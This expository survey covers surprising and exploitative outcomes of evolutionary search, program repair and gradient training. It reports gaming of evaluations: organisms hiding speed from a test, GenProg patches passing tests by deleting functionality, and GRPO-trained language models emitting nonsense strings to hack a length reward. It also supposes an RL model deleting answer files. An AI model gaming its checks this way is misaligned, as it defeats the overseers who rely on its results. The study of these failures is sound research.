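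Spinning may have won not only because of the size of its share. Watson and colleagues listed share size as one hypothesis among several, and they expected selection to favour looping anyway because it seemed to work better. The robots read their sensors slowly, so the hand-designed robot overshot if it drove at full speed, while the looping robots could go faster. The evolved robots reached the lamp more often than the hand-designed ones, but the statistical confidence was 93.5 per cent, just short of the usual 95.

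When two solutions score equally, however, how often random changes produce each one can by itself decide which evolves. If one is produced 100 times as often as the other, it appears first about 99 per cent of the time. Once its descendants fill the population, selection does not help the rarer solution replace them, because it scores no better.

### Why random genomes favour simple outputs

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, give a general reason to expect such unequal shares. They consider any fixed rule that turns inputs, such as genomes, into outputs, such as shapes or behaviours. If P(x) is the probability that a random input produces the output x, they argue that for many such rules:

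P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK(x) − b)

Here K(x) is an estimate of the complexity of the output x, and a and b are constants that depend on the rule but not on x. The true complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces x. No general method can calculate this, so K(x) is based on how well a description of x compresses.

Anyone who knows the rule can list every output with its probability and give each one a code name, with shorter names for more probable outputs. A standard method gives an output x with probability P a name of about log₂(1/P) binary digits. The rule and the name are enough to reconstruct x, so if the rule is short, x cannot be much more complex than its name. An output that one genome in 1,024 produces has a name of about 10 digits, so it must be simple.

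Dingle and colleagues tested the bound on the folding of RNA, a molecule built from four chemical letters, whose order determines its shape. There are about 10³³ sequences of 55 letters and about 10¹³ shapes, but more than half of the sequences fold into fewer than 0.1 per cent of the shapes. For this system, *a* is 0.32, so 10 extra units of complexity lower the maximum probability about ninefold. Dingle and colleagues found the same pattern in models of daily biological rhythms, plant growth and financial trading.

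The bound is only an upper limit, and many simple outputs are also rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) shows that the outputs furthest below the limit come from unusually simple inputs. Complex outputs can be common as a group because there are so many of them. The bound describes random genomes before selection has acted on them.

The rule itself must meet several conditions. It must be simple and nonlinear, with many outputs and far more inputs than outputs, and it must not produce mostly patterns that only look random. Dingle and colleagues show what can happen otherwise with a rule based on a 32 × 32 grid of random numbers. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of its outputs came from more than half of its inputs, but the common outputs were no simpler than the rest. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability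 prior* (2022) notes that researchers still lack a full account of which systems favour simple outputs. (*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that neural networks do.)

### The EQU experiment

Few complex abilities appear in a random genome, so a search usually has to build them through intermediate forms. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) tested how much rewarding those forms matters. They used Avida, the artificial life platform in which programs run faster if they perform certain calculations.

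The hardest calculation, EQU, compares two 32-digit binary numbers and outputs a 1 wherever their digits match. Avida's language has only one logical instruction, nand, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five nand operations, and the shortest program the team could write for it had 19 instructions.

In the main experiment, the team also rewarded eight simpler functions. Performing the easiest doubled an organism's speed, and performing EQU multiplied it by 32. The team then repeated the experiment without the rewards for one or two of the simpler functions at a time, in all 36 possible combinations, and finally with a reward for EQU alone.

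| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between the first and last rows less than once in 200 million experiments. The EQU-only populations failed even though they tested more genomes, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million in the main experiment. They tested more because their genomes tended to be shorter and they reproduced faster. But the result does not prove that EQU cannot evolve without the simpler rewards. If 6 per cent of such populations evolved it, a sample of 50 would still include no successes about one time in 20.

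EQU evolved at least once in each of the 36 combinations, so an experimenter could not have prevented it by removing one or two of the simpler rewards. The solutions also differed in how many instructions they needed, from 17 to 43 when the team tested them by disabling one instruction at a time. The test undercounted the genome with the lowest figure, which contained some backup instructions that could each be disabled without harm. That figure therefore doesn't show that evolution found a shorter program than the team's own, which had 19 instructions.

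Lenski and colleagues also traced the ancestry of each population's first organism to perform EQU. In one population, the mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed a simpler function and cut the organism's expected replication rate by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that genome, but the next mutation in the same line produced EQU. When the team reversed the harmful mutation in the first organism that could perform EQU, it lost the ability.

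In five of the 23 successful populations, the mutation just before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on it. A search that accepted only improvements would have rejected those three mutations, one step before EQU evolved. Three cases are too few to show how much harmful mutations matter in general. In the article *Digital Evolution*, Lenski describes a more direct test, which checks each mutation before it enters the population and allows or blocks it according to its effect.

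### Novelty search

Researchers call a problem deceptive if reaching the goal requires passing through candidates with lower scores. For example, a robot in a maze that scores higher the closer it gets to the exit may get stuck in a dead end just beside the exit. To get out, it would first have to move away from the exit, which lowers its score.

Novelty search ignores the score and selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. Lehman and colleagues trace the idea to Picbreeder, a website where people evolve images by choosing which ones will be parents. Kenneth Stanley, one of its creators, was evolving pictures of an alien face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and looked like the wheels of a car. He soon had a good picture of a car, although he had not set out to make one.

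To run novelty search, the experimenter first decides how to describe a behaviour, for instance by where in the maze the robot stops. The algorithm then gives each candidate a novelty value:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

The terms d₁ to dₖ are the distances between the candidate's behaviour and the k most similar behaviours on record. Suppose four robots stop 1, 2, 3 and 10 metres along a corridor and k is 2. The robot at 2 metres is 1 metre from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 1. The robot at 10 metres is 7 and 8 metres from its two, so its novelty is 7.5 and it is the most likely to become a parent. Once several robots have stopped at a dead end, stopping there is no longer novel, so robots that do so are less likely to become parents. The search ends when a candidate happens to reach the goal.

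*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compared novelty search with a search that scored progress toward the goal. Novelty search did significantly better at navigating mazes and at making a simulated two-legged robot walk. In the harder mazes, it nearly always succeeded, while the goal-directed search almost always failed.

The student paper *NOVELEAT* describes a related experiment that started with images people had evolved on Picbreeder. Stanley and Brian Woolley tried to evolve each image again, using an algorithm with that image as its explicit goal, but the results never became as sophisticated as the originals.

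Novelty search still depends on how the experimenter chooses to describe behaviour. If behaviour is described by the stopping place in a maze, the search spreads through the maze, and the walls limit how many different places there are. A description with many more dimensions allows far more ways to be different, most of which may be irrelevant to the goal. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, note that novelty search works poorly when the range of possible behaviours is very large.

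### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune describe an algorithm called MAP-Elites that still scores candidates but makes each one compete only with others of the same kind. To define these kinds, the experimenter chooses some features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides the possible combinations into cells.

1. It generates random genomes, tests them and stores the highest scorer in each cell.
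2. It picks an occupied cell at random, then copies and mutates the genome there.
3. It measures the offspring's score and features to find out which cell it belongs in.
4. If that cell is empty, or its occupant has a lower score, the offspring takes the place. The algorithm then returns to the second step.

Cully's team used MAP-Elites for the six-legged robot whose simulated version learned to walk on its elbows. Each foot's share of time on the ground was one feature, and dividing each share into five levels, for example, would give 5⁶, or 15,625, cells. An upside-down gait could survive even if it was slower than a normal one, because it competed only with gaits that used the feet equally little. The simulator also ignored the first few tenths of a second, which gave the robot time to flip over. After the team damaged the real robot, the robot used this collection of gaits to find, in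 under two minutes, one that still worked.

An offspring often lands in a different cell from its parent, so progress in one part of the map can help another. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for individual cells than separate searches for each cell did. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) argues that the best genomes for very different behaviours tend to lie in one small part of the genome space. If so, a modest change to a working genome may be enough to make a robot behave in an entirely new way.

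A filled cell proves that a behaviour is possible, at least in the simulator, but an empty cell does not prove the opposite. Mouret and Clune point out that a cell may stay empty because no genome belongs there or because the search has not found one. Cully's team had expected the elbow-walker's cell to stay empty for the first reason. (Agents trained by gradient descent have also found ways to move without using their feet.)

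MAP-Elites produced another surprise with a robot arm that had to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. Lehman and colleagues report that the experimenters then disabled the gripper's motor control, so that it could not open or close on its own, and expected the arm only to push the box around clumsily. Instead, the search found a movement that brought the box close to the arm's base and then swept the gripper quickly across the table. The fingers could still move if something pushed them hard enough, and the impact forced them open around the box. The arm could then carry the box to many different places.

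Such discoveries do not require MAP-Elites. In one experiment, a bug disabled a simulated arm's main motor, and the search still found a way to turn the arm by inertia. The only goal was to reach a target point in mid-air. The search took five times as long as in earlier experiments, which made the researchers suspicious enough to watch the arm and find the bug. The bug had ruled out the easy solution but not a harder one, which the longer search found.

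### Bloat and falling mutation rates

A search also favours whatever survives copying, even when it doesn't improve the score. In early genetic programming, the evolved programs kept growing until the algorithm became very slow. Researchers called this bloat and found they could delete much of the extra code without changing what the programs did.

Lehman and colleagues explain that most changes to working code do damage, while useless code can change without harm. Suppose a program has 20 working instructions, each offspring receives one random change, and any change to a working instruction is fatal. If the program also has 20 useless instructions, half its offspring survive. If it has 180 useless instructions, 90 per cent survive. Although both programs have the same score, the longer one has 1.8 times as many surviving offspring per generation and more than 350 times as many after ten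 generations.

This advantage depends on how mutation works. If each instruction has its own fixed chance of changing, as in Mitchell's example of one flip per thousand digits, adding useless code does not protect the working code. But genetic programming often replaces one branch per offspring, so the chance of hitting a particular working branch falls as the program grows.

The same process can eliminate mutation. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers let the mutation rate evolve. This was widely expected to improve results, but the populations evolved to stop mutating entirely. Organisms that mutated less had more healthy offspring straight away, while the benefits of a rare improvement would have come much later. Bloat causes a similar problem, because useless code absorbs helpful changes as well as harmful ones. In both cases, the population preserved its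 current solution more reliably but became less able to improve on it.

Mutation does not disappear when selection stops favouring immediate improvement. Novelty search, for example, rewards an exact copy very little because the copy behaves just like its parent.

### Doubled genomes and parts that could not disappear

In another Avida study, reviewers noticed that the results fell into two groups. Organisms in one group had genomes of about 50 instructions, like their ancestor, while those in the other had about twice as many. Lehman and colleagues explain that the organisms had found an unplanned way to duplicate their whole genomes.

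An Avida organism copies itself with a loop that copies one instruction, checks whether it was the last one in the genome, and repeats if it was not. In some organisms with an odd number of instructions, a mutation inserted a second copy instruction into the loop, so the loop checked only after every two copies. With 51 instructions, it checked after 50 and 52 copies and missed the end of the genome at 51. Avida genomes are circular, so the loop continued from the beginning. It reached the end again after 102 copies, an even number, so the check stopped it, and the offspring had two complete copies of the genome.

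Evolved designs can also reflect what mutation cannot do. Some of Krčah's simulated swimmers had a small fin on their backs with no obvious purpose. The fin had started as a large block that was added at random early in the creature's evolution and later got in the way of swimming. The algorithm could not delete body parts, so a series of mutations shrank the block to the minimum size and moved it to where it caused the least drag. An observer who assumed that every part had a function would have misread the design.

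In Aevol, a system that models bacterial genomes, the same kind of limit preserved an ability that carried a fitness penalty. Researchers evolved organisms that released a molecule which helped their neighbours, then increased the penalty for producing it. Most populations soon lost the ability, but some consistently kept it, even when the researchers repeated this second stage many times from the same starting population. In those populations, the genes for the molecule often overlapped with genes essential to metabolism, so a mutation that removed the ability was likely to damage metabolism as well.

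## Which features predicted the surprises

Nearly every case so far has an explanation. Whether the causes can serve as warning signs depends on how researchers gathered the cases and on what happened in the experiments that surprised nobody.

### Ninety stories and no denominator

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists in the field, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for a "greatest hits" collection. They did not ask about uneventful experiments, and nobody knows how many there were. The share of experiments that led to a submission would be 9 per cent if there were 1,000 experiments in total, and less than 0.1 per cent if there were 100,000.

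Surprise may be common, as Lehman and colleagues argue from the number and variety of the stories, but a large field could produce 90 good stories over several decades even if surprises were rare. The 26 cases that Dharna and colleagues collected from other kinds of machine learning have the same limitation.

Other biases make surprises look rarer than they are. Researchers usually publish only the final version of an experiment. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, adds that researchers tend to see a badly chosen score as their own mistake and fix it before the formal experiment begins, so exploits may be more common than published work indicates. He also notes that most simulated worlds contain only what the task requires. A robot cannot break a vase in a world that contains only walls and a light switch, so these experiments reveal little about harmful side effects.

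The missing experiments, those that produced no surprise, matter just as much for claims about causes. Suppose 10 per cent of all experiments produce a surprise, and 80 per cent of those used tests that never varied. If 80 per cent of the uneventful experiments also used such tests, unvarying tests predict nothing, and the chance of a surprise with them is still 10 per cent. If only 20 per cent of the uneventful experiments used them, the chance is 31 per cent. We can use a collection of surprises to estimate how many surprising experiments had unvarying tests, but not how many uneventful ones did.

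### Hindsight

Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened, also affects any list of causes. Once we know that Sims's creatures fell over, we can see that his score ignored where their speed came from. The score also ignored their colour, symmetry and energy use, but someone explaining the surprise afterwards overlooks those omissions because they caused no trouble.

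One remedy is to write down expectations before the experiment. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, a short version of their 1999 article *Design, Observation, Surprise!*, suggest this as part of a test for emergence, the appearance of large-scale behaviour that nobody programmed directly. Their test has three conditions:

- Design: someone built the system by specifying small, local interactions.
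- Observation: an observer who fully understands the design describes the system's overall behaviour in different terms.
- Surprise: the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to that observer.

Whether a system passes Ronald and colleagues' test for surprise depends on what the observer knows, so a feature that predicted surprises in 1990 may not do so now. A simulated flock of birds, in which each bird follows three rules about its neighbours, would clearly have passed in 1987, but they say it could now fail because the technique has become so familiar in computer graphics. They also fail a robot that follows walls by combining two simpler behaviours, seeking walls and avoiding obstacles, because an observer can easily work out the result.

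### A count from program repair

Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey of how often researchers' results surprise them, but apparently nobody has published one. Program repair research provides something close to a rate of surprises, because researchers run repair systems on fixed lists of bugs and report how many the systems fixed.

Qi, Long and colleagues checked the published repairs from GenProg and two related systems (*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, 2015). GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs. For 37 of the 55, none of the repairs gave correct output even on the inputs in the original tests. Some of the acceptance tests had checked only that the program finished without signalling an error. The other 18 bugs each had a repair that gave correct output on the test inputs, but GenProg had correctly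 repaired only two of them.

Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, for example by deleting a line or making a function return early.

| System | Bugs with a repair that passed the tests | Bugs with a correct repair | Share without a correct repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg (evolutionary search) | 18 | 2 | 89% |
| RSRepair (random search) | 10 | 2 | 80% |
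| AE (a variant of GenProg) | 27 | 3 | 89% |
| Kali (deletion only) | 27 | 3 | 89% |

The numbers are small, but random search failed about as often as evolution. Every system accepted any repair that passed a limited set of tests. Of the 110 GenProg repairs that passed, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion.

These figures measure exploits rather than surprises, because nobody recorded what the developers expected for each bug. But other researchers later described the 55 bugs as repaired, so at least some experts had not expected the result. GenProg also did badly on real Java programs, where most of its repairs were incorrect according to a manual check cited in *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020).

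The rate varies between systems. *CodeMechanic* (2026) describes a more recent, non-evolutionary system for repairing security flaws. Of the system's 51 repairs that passed validation, 17 (a third) broke intended functions. Some of the other 34 may silently mishandle malformed input.

### Seven candidate features

The cases suggest seven features that might make a surprise more likely:

- Incomplete score: the score leaves out part of the goal.
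- Easy route: the search can reach the surprising solution more easily than the expected one.
- Unlisted resource: candidates can use a physical effect, a simulator error or a detail of the software that the experimenters did not list.
- Unvarying tests: the solution relies on something that stays the same in every test but could be different elsewhere.
- Many and diverse candidates: the search tries a large number of different solutions.
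- Expressive representation: a genome can encode the surprising solution.
- Other adapting agents: the solution depends on neighbours or competitors that are evolving too.

Every evolutionary search tries many candidates and can find only solutions that its genomes can encode. Because every case has these two features, the table covers only the other five. A question mark means that nobody measured which solution was easier to reach.

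| Case | Incomplete score | Easy route | Unlisted resource | Unvarying tests | Other adapting agents | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatures that fell instead of walking | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Letting them settle first stopped it |
| Sorting program that returned an empty list | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | More tests led to a better repair |
| Agents that chose food without sensing it | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Random order stopped it |
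| Swimmers that twitched | No | ? | Yes | No | No | A more accurate simulator stopped it |
| Doom players that exploited a learned model | No | ? | Yes | Yes | No | More randomness improved real play |
| Tone-detecting circuit | No | ? | Yes | Yes | No | Performance fell elsewhere on the chip |
| Oscillator that was really a radio | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | No | None reported |
| Parasites in Tierra | No set score | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | None reported |
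| Organisms that hid their speed from a test | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Random inputs led to a new exploit |
| Robots that spun toward a light | No | Yes | No | No | No | None reported |
| Robot that walked on its elbows | No | No | No | No | No | None reported |
| Organism that counted its steps | No | No | No | Yes | No | None reported |

Some of these entries are debatable. Sims's creatures arguably used an unlisted resource, the energy stored in their height. The sorting program faced the same tests every time, but an empty list would have passed whatever numbers the tests used, so varying them would not have helped. The column totals mean little, because a different dozen cases would give different totals.

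The elbow-walker has none of the five features. It came from a search for diverse solutions, a feature that the table leaves out.

### Changing one feature at a time

The best evidence that a feature predicts surprises comes from running the same search with and without it. If an experimenter changes one thing and the surprise disappears, that is also useful evidence, although a single new run might lack the surprise by chance. A feature's mere presence in a surprising case is weak evidence.

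By this standard, there is good evidence that unvarying tests lead to exploits. Jakobi and colleagues compared several levels of randomness, as did Ha and Schmidhuber. A moderate level gave the best results on the real robot in the first study and in the real game in the second. Randomising the order of the food also removed a shortcut.

Strong evidence also supports the representation as a predictor. Self-copying programs arose from random code in Forth and BFF but not in SUBLEQ. These languages differ in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate a single cause. The experiment with Z80 machine code came closer to isolating one, because the team removed only a few copying instructions. A different kind of replicator then evolved.

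Incomplete scores cause exploits but predict them poorly. Qi and colleagues reran every GenProg search that had produced an incorrect repair, using corrected scripts and extra tests that exposed the faults. The old repairs could no longer pass, and the searches found no new ones, correct or incorrect. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) summarises a second study, which found that tests covering more of a program led to better repairs. But nearly every score leaves something out, including the scores in experiments that produced no surprises. Knowing that a score is incomplete is therefore little help in predicting an exploit unless one also knows whether the search can easily use the gap.

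The reruns also show that GenProg's success stories were not typical. One extra test was enough to get a good repair for the small web server, but these larger programs needed repairs that GenProg may have been unable to write. A later system could express correct repairs for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could express correct repairs for only three of those 20.

This supports the idea that evolution is more likely to find solutions that are easy to reach. Deletions were easy to make, correct repairs were often out of reach, and a system limited to deletions passed the tests for more bugs than GenProg did. The spinning robots also fit this idea, since most of the possible networks always turned the same way. The best-controlled evidence, the EQU experiment in Avida, concerns a valid solution rather than an exploit. EQU evolved in nearly half the populations when simpler functions also earned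 rewards, and in none when only EQU did.

The same experiment weakens the case that testing more genomes predicts surprises, because the populations rewarded only for EQU tested more genomes and still failed to evolve it. A longer search is in theory more likely to include a rare exploit, but none of the 12 cases tests this by comparing short and long searches. The maze experiments with novelty search provide better support for diversity as a predictor.

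There is strong evidence that individual solutions used unlisted resources, but only weak evidence about how often such solutions arise. One of Layzell's circuits stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope, so it certainly used the oscilloscope. However, nobody repeated the radio experiment many times in a room shielded from radio waves to see how the results changed.

The evidence that other adapting agents contributed to the surprises is mostly that they were present in the cases. Ray compared a community with and without a parasite, but he measured which programs survived, not how many new strategies appeared.

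### Predicting an exploit and predicting its form

A researcher may be able to predict that a search will produce some exploit without knowing what it will be. In program repair, for example, Qi and colleagues examined 11 bugs from the earliest GenProg papers. The repairs for nine of them were incorrect, and the repairs for nine simply deleted functionality. A researcher with those figures could have correctly guessed that most of GenProg's later repairs would also be wrong and that most would be deletions, but those guesses would not have identified which function a repair would delete.

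An incomplete score and a long search are reasons to expect some kind of exploit. The representation and the ease of reaching different solutions are more useful for predicting its form, and researchers can sometimes measure them in advance. For example, running a deletion-only system such as Kali before the real search would show which functions can be removed without failing the tests.

Unlisted resources are the hardest to turn into specific predictions, because an experimenter who could name the resource would have listed it. Even so, anyone who evolves a circuit on a single chip can expect it to depend on something peculiar to that chip, which is enough reason to test it on a second one. Running tests that the search never used and regularly looking at the evolved solutions, which Lehman and colleagues recommend, also work without a specific prediction.

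Patching a score in advance requires predicting the specific exploit, and patches often fail for this reason. Ofria's randomised inputs, for example, blocked the exploit he knew about but not the next one.

In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) use the term "unsurprising surprise" for a surprise that people expect in general but not in detail. Their example is an imaginary robot that evolves to clean office floors and picks up 72 per cent of the rubbish. Its designer expected evolution to produce something useful, but can't fully explain how the robot works or say what it would do in another building. Ronald and Sipper conclude that such products need extremely rigorous testing, because no theory defines the limits within which they can be trusted.

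To test the seven features properly, researchers would have to record which ones were present before each run, forecast whether the run would produce a surprise, and count the runs that produced none. Agents trained by gradient descent at least provide cases that were not used to draw up the list.

### Does computer science make surprise unavoidable?

Lehman and colleagues give a more general reason to expect surprises, which is that nobody can predict the outcome of many programs without running them. This result goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. If a perfect predictor could determine, for any program, whether it will eventually stop, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted. The program would run forever if the prediction was "stops" and stop if it was "runs forever". The prediction would be wrong either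 way, so no perfect predictor exists.

No single method can predict every program, but people can still predict particular ones. In Goldberg's five-digit example, no genome can score more than 961, whatever the random numbers are.

Most evolutionary searches also have a fixed number of generations and a time limit for each candidate. Such a search always stops, so the theorem does not prevent anyone from determining its outcome. In practice, though, there may be no quicker way to determine it than to run the search. Thompson's circuit differs because its most puzzling behaviour came from the physics of a chip rather than from a program.

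An unpredictable result is also not always a surprise. Nobody can predict the roll of a fair die, but nobody is surprised when it lands on four. Some of the surprises were easy to predict. An empty list contains nothing out of order, and a line of algebra shows that the Euler method adds energy to a spring. The experimenters were surprised because they had not considered either point.

The theorem applies equally to ordinary software and evolutionary algorithms, so it cannot explain why evolution seems to surprise people more. Ronald and Sipper contrast their cleaning robot with a mail cart that follows a painted line. An engineer who lays out the line expects no surprises, because geometry and experience with such carts are enough to predict the route.

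Experimenters can also rule out some outcomes without predicting the rest. For example, if the candidate programs have no permission to delete files, none of them can delete the files that hold the correct answers.

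## How gradient training differs from evolutionary search

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from searches that change candidates at random and keep the better ones. Gradient descent instead calculates which way to change each parameter, so lessons from evolutionary search apply to it only where that difference doesn't matter.

### Three update rules

Let θ stand for all of a network's parameters and L(θ) for its error. The gradient, written ∇L(θ), lists how steeply the error rises with each parameter. Gradient descent takes a small step the other way, with step size η:

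new θ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Backpropagation calculates all the slopes in one backward pass through the network, but it needs a differentiable error formula. Pretraining provides one by comparing the network's prediction with the actual next word.

A reward often comes from a test program, a game or a person, and backpropagation can't pass through any of these. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by differentiating the probabilities of the network's own outputs. If the network produces output y with probability π(y) and receives reward R(y), the policy-gradient estimator is:

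∇(expected reward) = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)]

E is the average over outputs sampled from the network. A step in this direction makes highly rewarded outputs more likely.

Evolution strategies, a family of evolutionary algorithms, don't differentiate anything. The version that OpenAI researchers popularised in 2017 adds random noise ε, scaled by σ, to every parameter. It scores each altered network with the function f, then moves the parameters toward the noise that scored well. *A Scalable Finite Difference Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the estimator as:

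(1/σ) E[f(θ + σε) ε]

This algorithm is less like natural evolution than those of Sims or Thompson. It has a single parent, and the next parent is a weighted blend of all the offspring, including the bad ones.

### One step with one parameter

Suppose a network has one parameter, θ, and answers "yes" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The parameter starts at 0, so p starts at 0.5, and the right answer is "yes".

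In pretraining, the error is −log p, and its downhill slope is 1 − p, which is 0.5 here. With a step size of 1, one update raises θ from 0 to 0.5 and p from 0.5 to 0.62.

In a reinforcement learning example, "yes" earns a reward of 1 and "no" earns 0. Half the time, the network answers "yes" and the gradient estimate is 0.5. The other half, it answers "no" and the estimate is 0, so the average is 0.25.

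The evolution strategy, with σ = 0.1, tests ε = 1 and ε = −1. The altered networks have expected rewards of 0.525 and 0.475. Multiplying each reward by its ε and averaging gives 0.025, and dividing by σ gives 0.25. Reinforcement learning gives the same value because both methods estimate the slope of the expected reward.

Reinforcement learning differs much more from pretraining when the model rarely produces the right answer. If the probability of the right answer, p, is 0.001, the pretraining slope is 0.999, close to its maximum. Reinforcement learning samples the right answer about once in 1,000 attempts and, in this simple form, learns nothing from the other attempts, so its average slope is only about 0.001. Pretraining supplies the right answer, but reinforcement learning, like evolution, can build only on successes it happens to produce.

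### Which features apply to each stage

Most of the seven features that might make a surprise more likely apply to both stages of training, but in different ways. The table's entries are judgements based on how each stage works, not measurements.

| Feature | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete score | Yes: likely text is not always true or useful | Yes: the reward stands in for a goal |
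| Easy route | Yes: some patterns are easier to learn | Yes: the model already produces some behaviours often |
| Unlisted resource | Rarely: the error is a fixed formula | Yes, if outputs can affect the evaluator or its surroundings |
| Unvarying tests | Yes: the data contain accidental regularities | Yes, if the tasks share a quirk |
| Many and diverse candidates | No: training adjusts one network | Partly: one network produces many outputs |
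| Expressive representation | Yes | Yes |
| Other adapting agents | No | Only if other agents or the evaluator also learn |

The biggest difference is in whether the system can use resources its designers didn't plan for. During pretraining, the text already exists and the network's predictions can't change it, so the network can't delete the files that hold the correct answers, as GenProg did. In reinforcement learning, a network that can run commands might delete such files.

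Pretraining also affects what reinforcement learning can find. An untrained network would almost never write a working program by chance, but a pretrained one often does. Pretraining therefore makes intended solutions much easier to reach, along with any unintended ones that resemble what the model has read.

### How closely the two updates agree

The main practical difference, which the one-parameter example doesn't show, is how many tests an evolution strategy needs. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a network of about 3.3 million parameters to recognise handwritten digits. For each small batch of images, they compared the true gradient with an estimate from 10,000 randomly altered networks. The correlation averaged only 3.9 per cent, whereas the true gradients for two different batches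 had a correlation of 39 per cent.

Even so, the evolution strategy reached 96.99 per cent accuracy after 2,000 steps, compared with 98.69 per cent for gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues then added random noise to the true gradient until its correlation with the original also fell to 3.9 per cent. This noisy gradient descent produced almost the same learning curve as the evolution strategy, including the small fluctuations.

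Geometry explains the low correlation. An estimate from k random directions in a space of P dimensions has a correlation with the true gradient of about:

√(k / (k + P))

OpenAI's version tests each direction both forwards and backwards, so 10,000 altered networks cover 5,000 directions. If Zhang and colleagues did the same, the formula gives a correlation of 3.9 per cent, which matches their result. They estimated that a correlation of 20 per cent would bring accuracy close to gradient descent's, and they needed about 274,000 altered networks to reach it, which also fits the formula.

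On this evidence, an evolution strategy that makes small changes is a form of gradient descent that is noisier and needs more computation. If the slope of the score leads toward an exploit, both methods will tend to follow it. The result applies less to the algorithms behind most of the earlier cases, which follow the slope less accurately and can keep several different solutions at once. Handwritten digits are also an easy case because the true gradient is available, while in reinforcement learning both methods have to estimate it.

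### Preferring solutions that tolerate change

With larger random changes, the two methods behave differently. An evolution strategy raises the average score of the whole cloud of altered networks, while gradient descent improves the single network at the centre. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) first showed the difference on artificial landscapes with two parameters. One was a hill with a small hole at its peak, where the score was zero. When the cloud was wide, its centre settled inside the hole because most of the cloud lay on the high ground around it. The centre of a very narrow cloud stopped at the edge of the hole, much as a gradient method did.

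The team then trained networks of about 167,000 parameters to make a simulated humanoid walk, using an evolution strategy, a conventional genetic algorithm and TRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method. They chose ten networks with similar scores from each method, added random noise to the parameters and measured how much of its score each network kept. The evolution strategy's networks kept significantly more than the others. TRPO's came second and the genetic algorithm's came last, even though the genetic algorithm also relies on random changes. Evolutionary methods therefore don't all favor robust solutions.

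*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) challenges the distinction by arguing that, as the number of parameters grows, the evolutionary estimate approaches an ordinary finite difference (the change in score over a step, divided by the step's length). But a finite difference over a large step is not the slope at a point, so the two results are compatible.

This preference could block some exploits, much as random noise in a simulator can. An exploit that works in only a few of the altered networks has a low average score, so the evolution strategy favours a legitimate solution that works in all of them. It does not penalise an exploit that still works when the parameters change.

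### Evolution strategies on language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied evolution strategies to every parameter of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. It used only 30 altered copies of the model per step, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. This probably works because most of the learning has already happened in pretraining, and the remaining adjustment may depend on relatively few directions in parameter space.

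One experiment trained a model to answer questions briefly. The reward measured only how close the answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer:

R = −|length of answer − length of shortest correct answer|

This score doesn't measure whether the answer is right. Qiu and colleagues compared the evolution strategy with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With little or no penalty for departing from the original model, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsensical symbols. This is reward hacking, in which a system trained or instructed to raise a score does so through an exploit. A larger penalty prevented it. They saw no reward hacking with the evolution strategy, even though it had no such penalty, and its rewards were about as high as GRPO's.

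They suggest that an exploit is rarely surrounded by good solutions, which is the robustness argument again. They also note that GRPO makes a random choice at every word, so it has many chances to produce a symbol that exploits the reward. But they did not test either explanation directly. Their main results include two evolution-strategy settings with four runs each. If one run in five led to reward hacking, all eight runs would still be clean 17 per cent of the time.

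Others dispute how well the evolution strategy performs. Qiu and colleagues reported that it beat reinforcement learning on all seven models they tested on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, ahead in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by a few points. On the smallest Llama model, both teams scored 15 to 17 per cent on Countdown with the evolution strategy, but with GRPO Qiu's team scored at most 14.5 per cent and Abdi's scored 37.6 per cent. Much of the disagreement on that model therefore seems to come from how each team ran GRPO.

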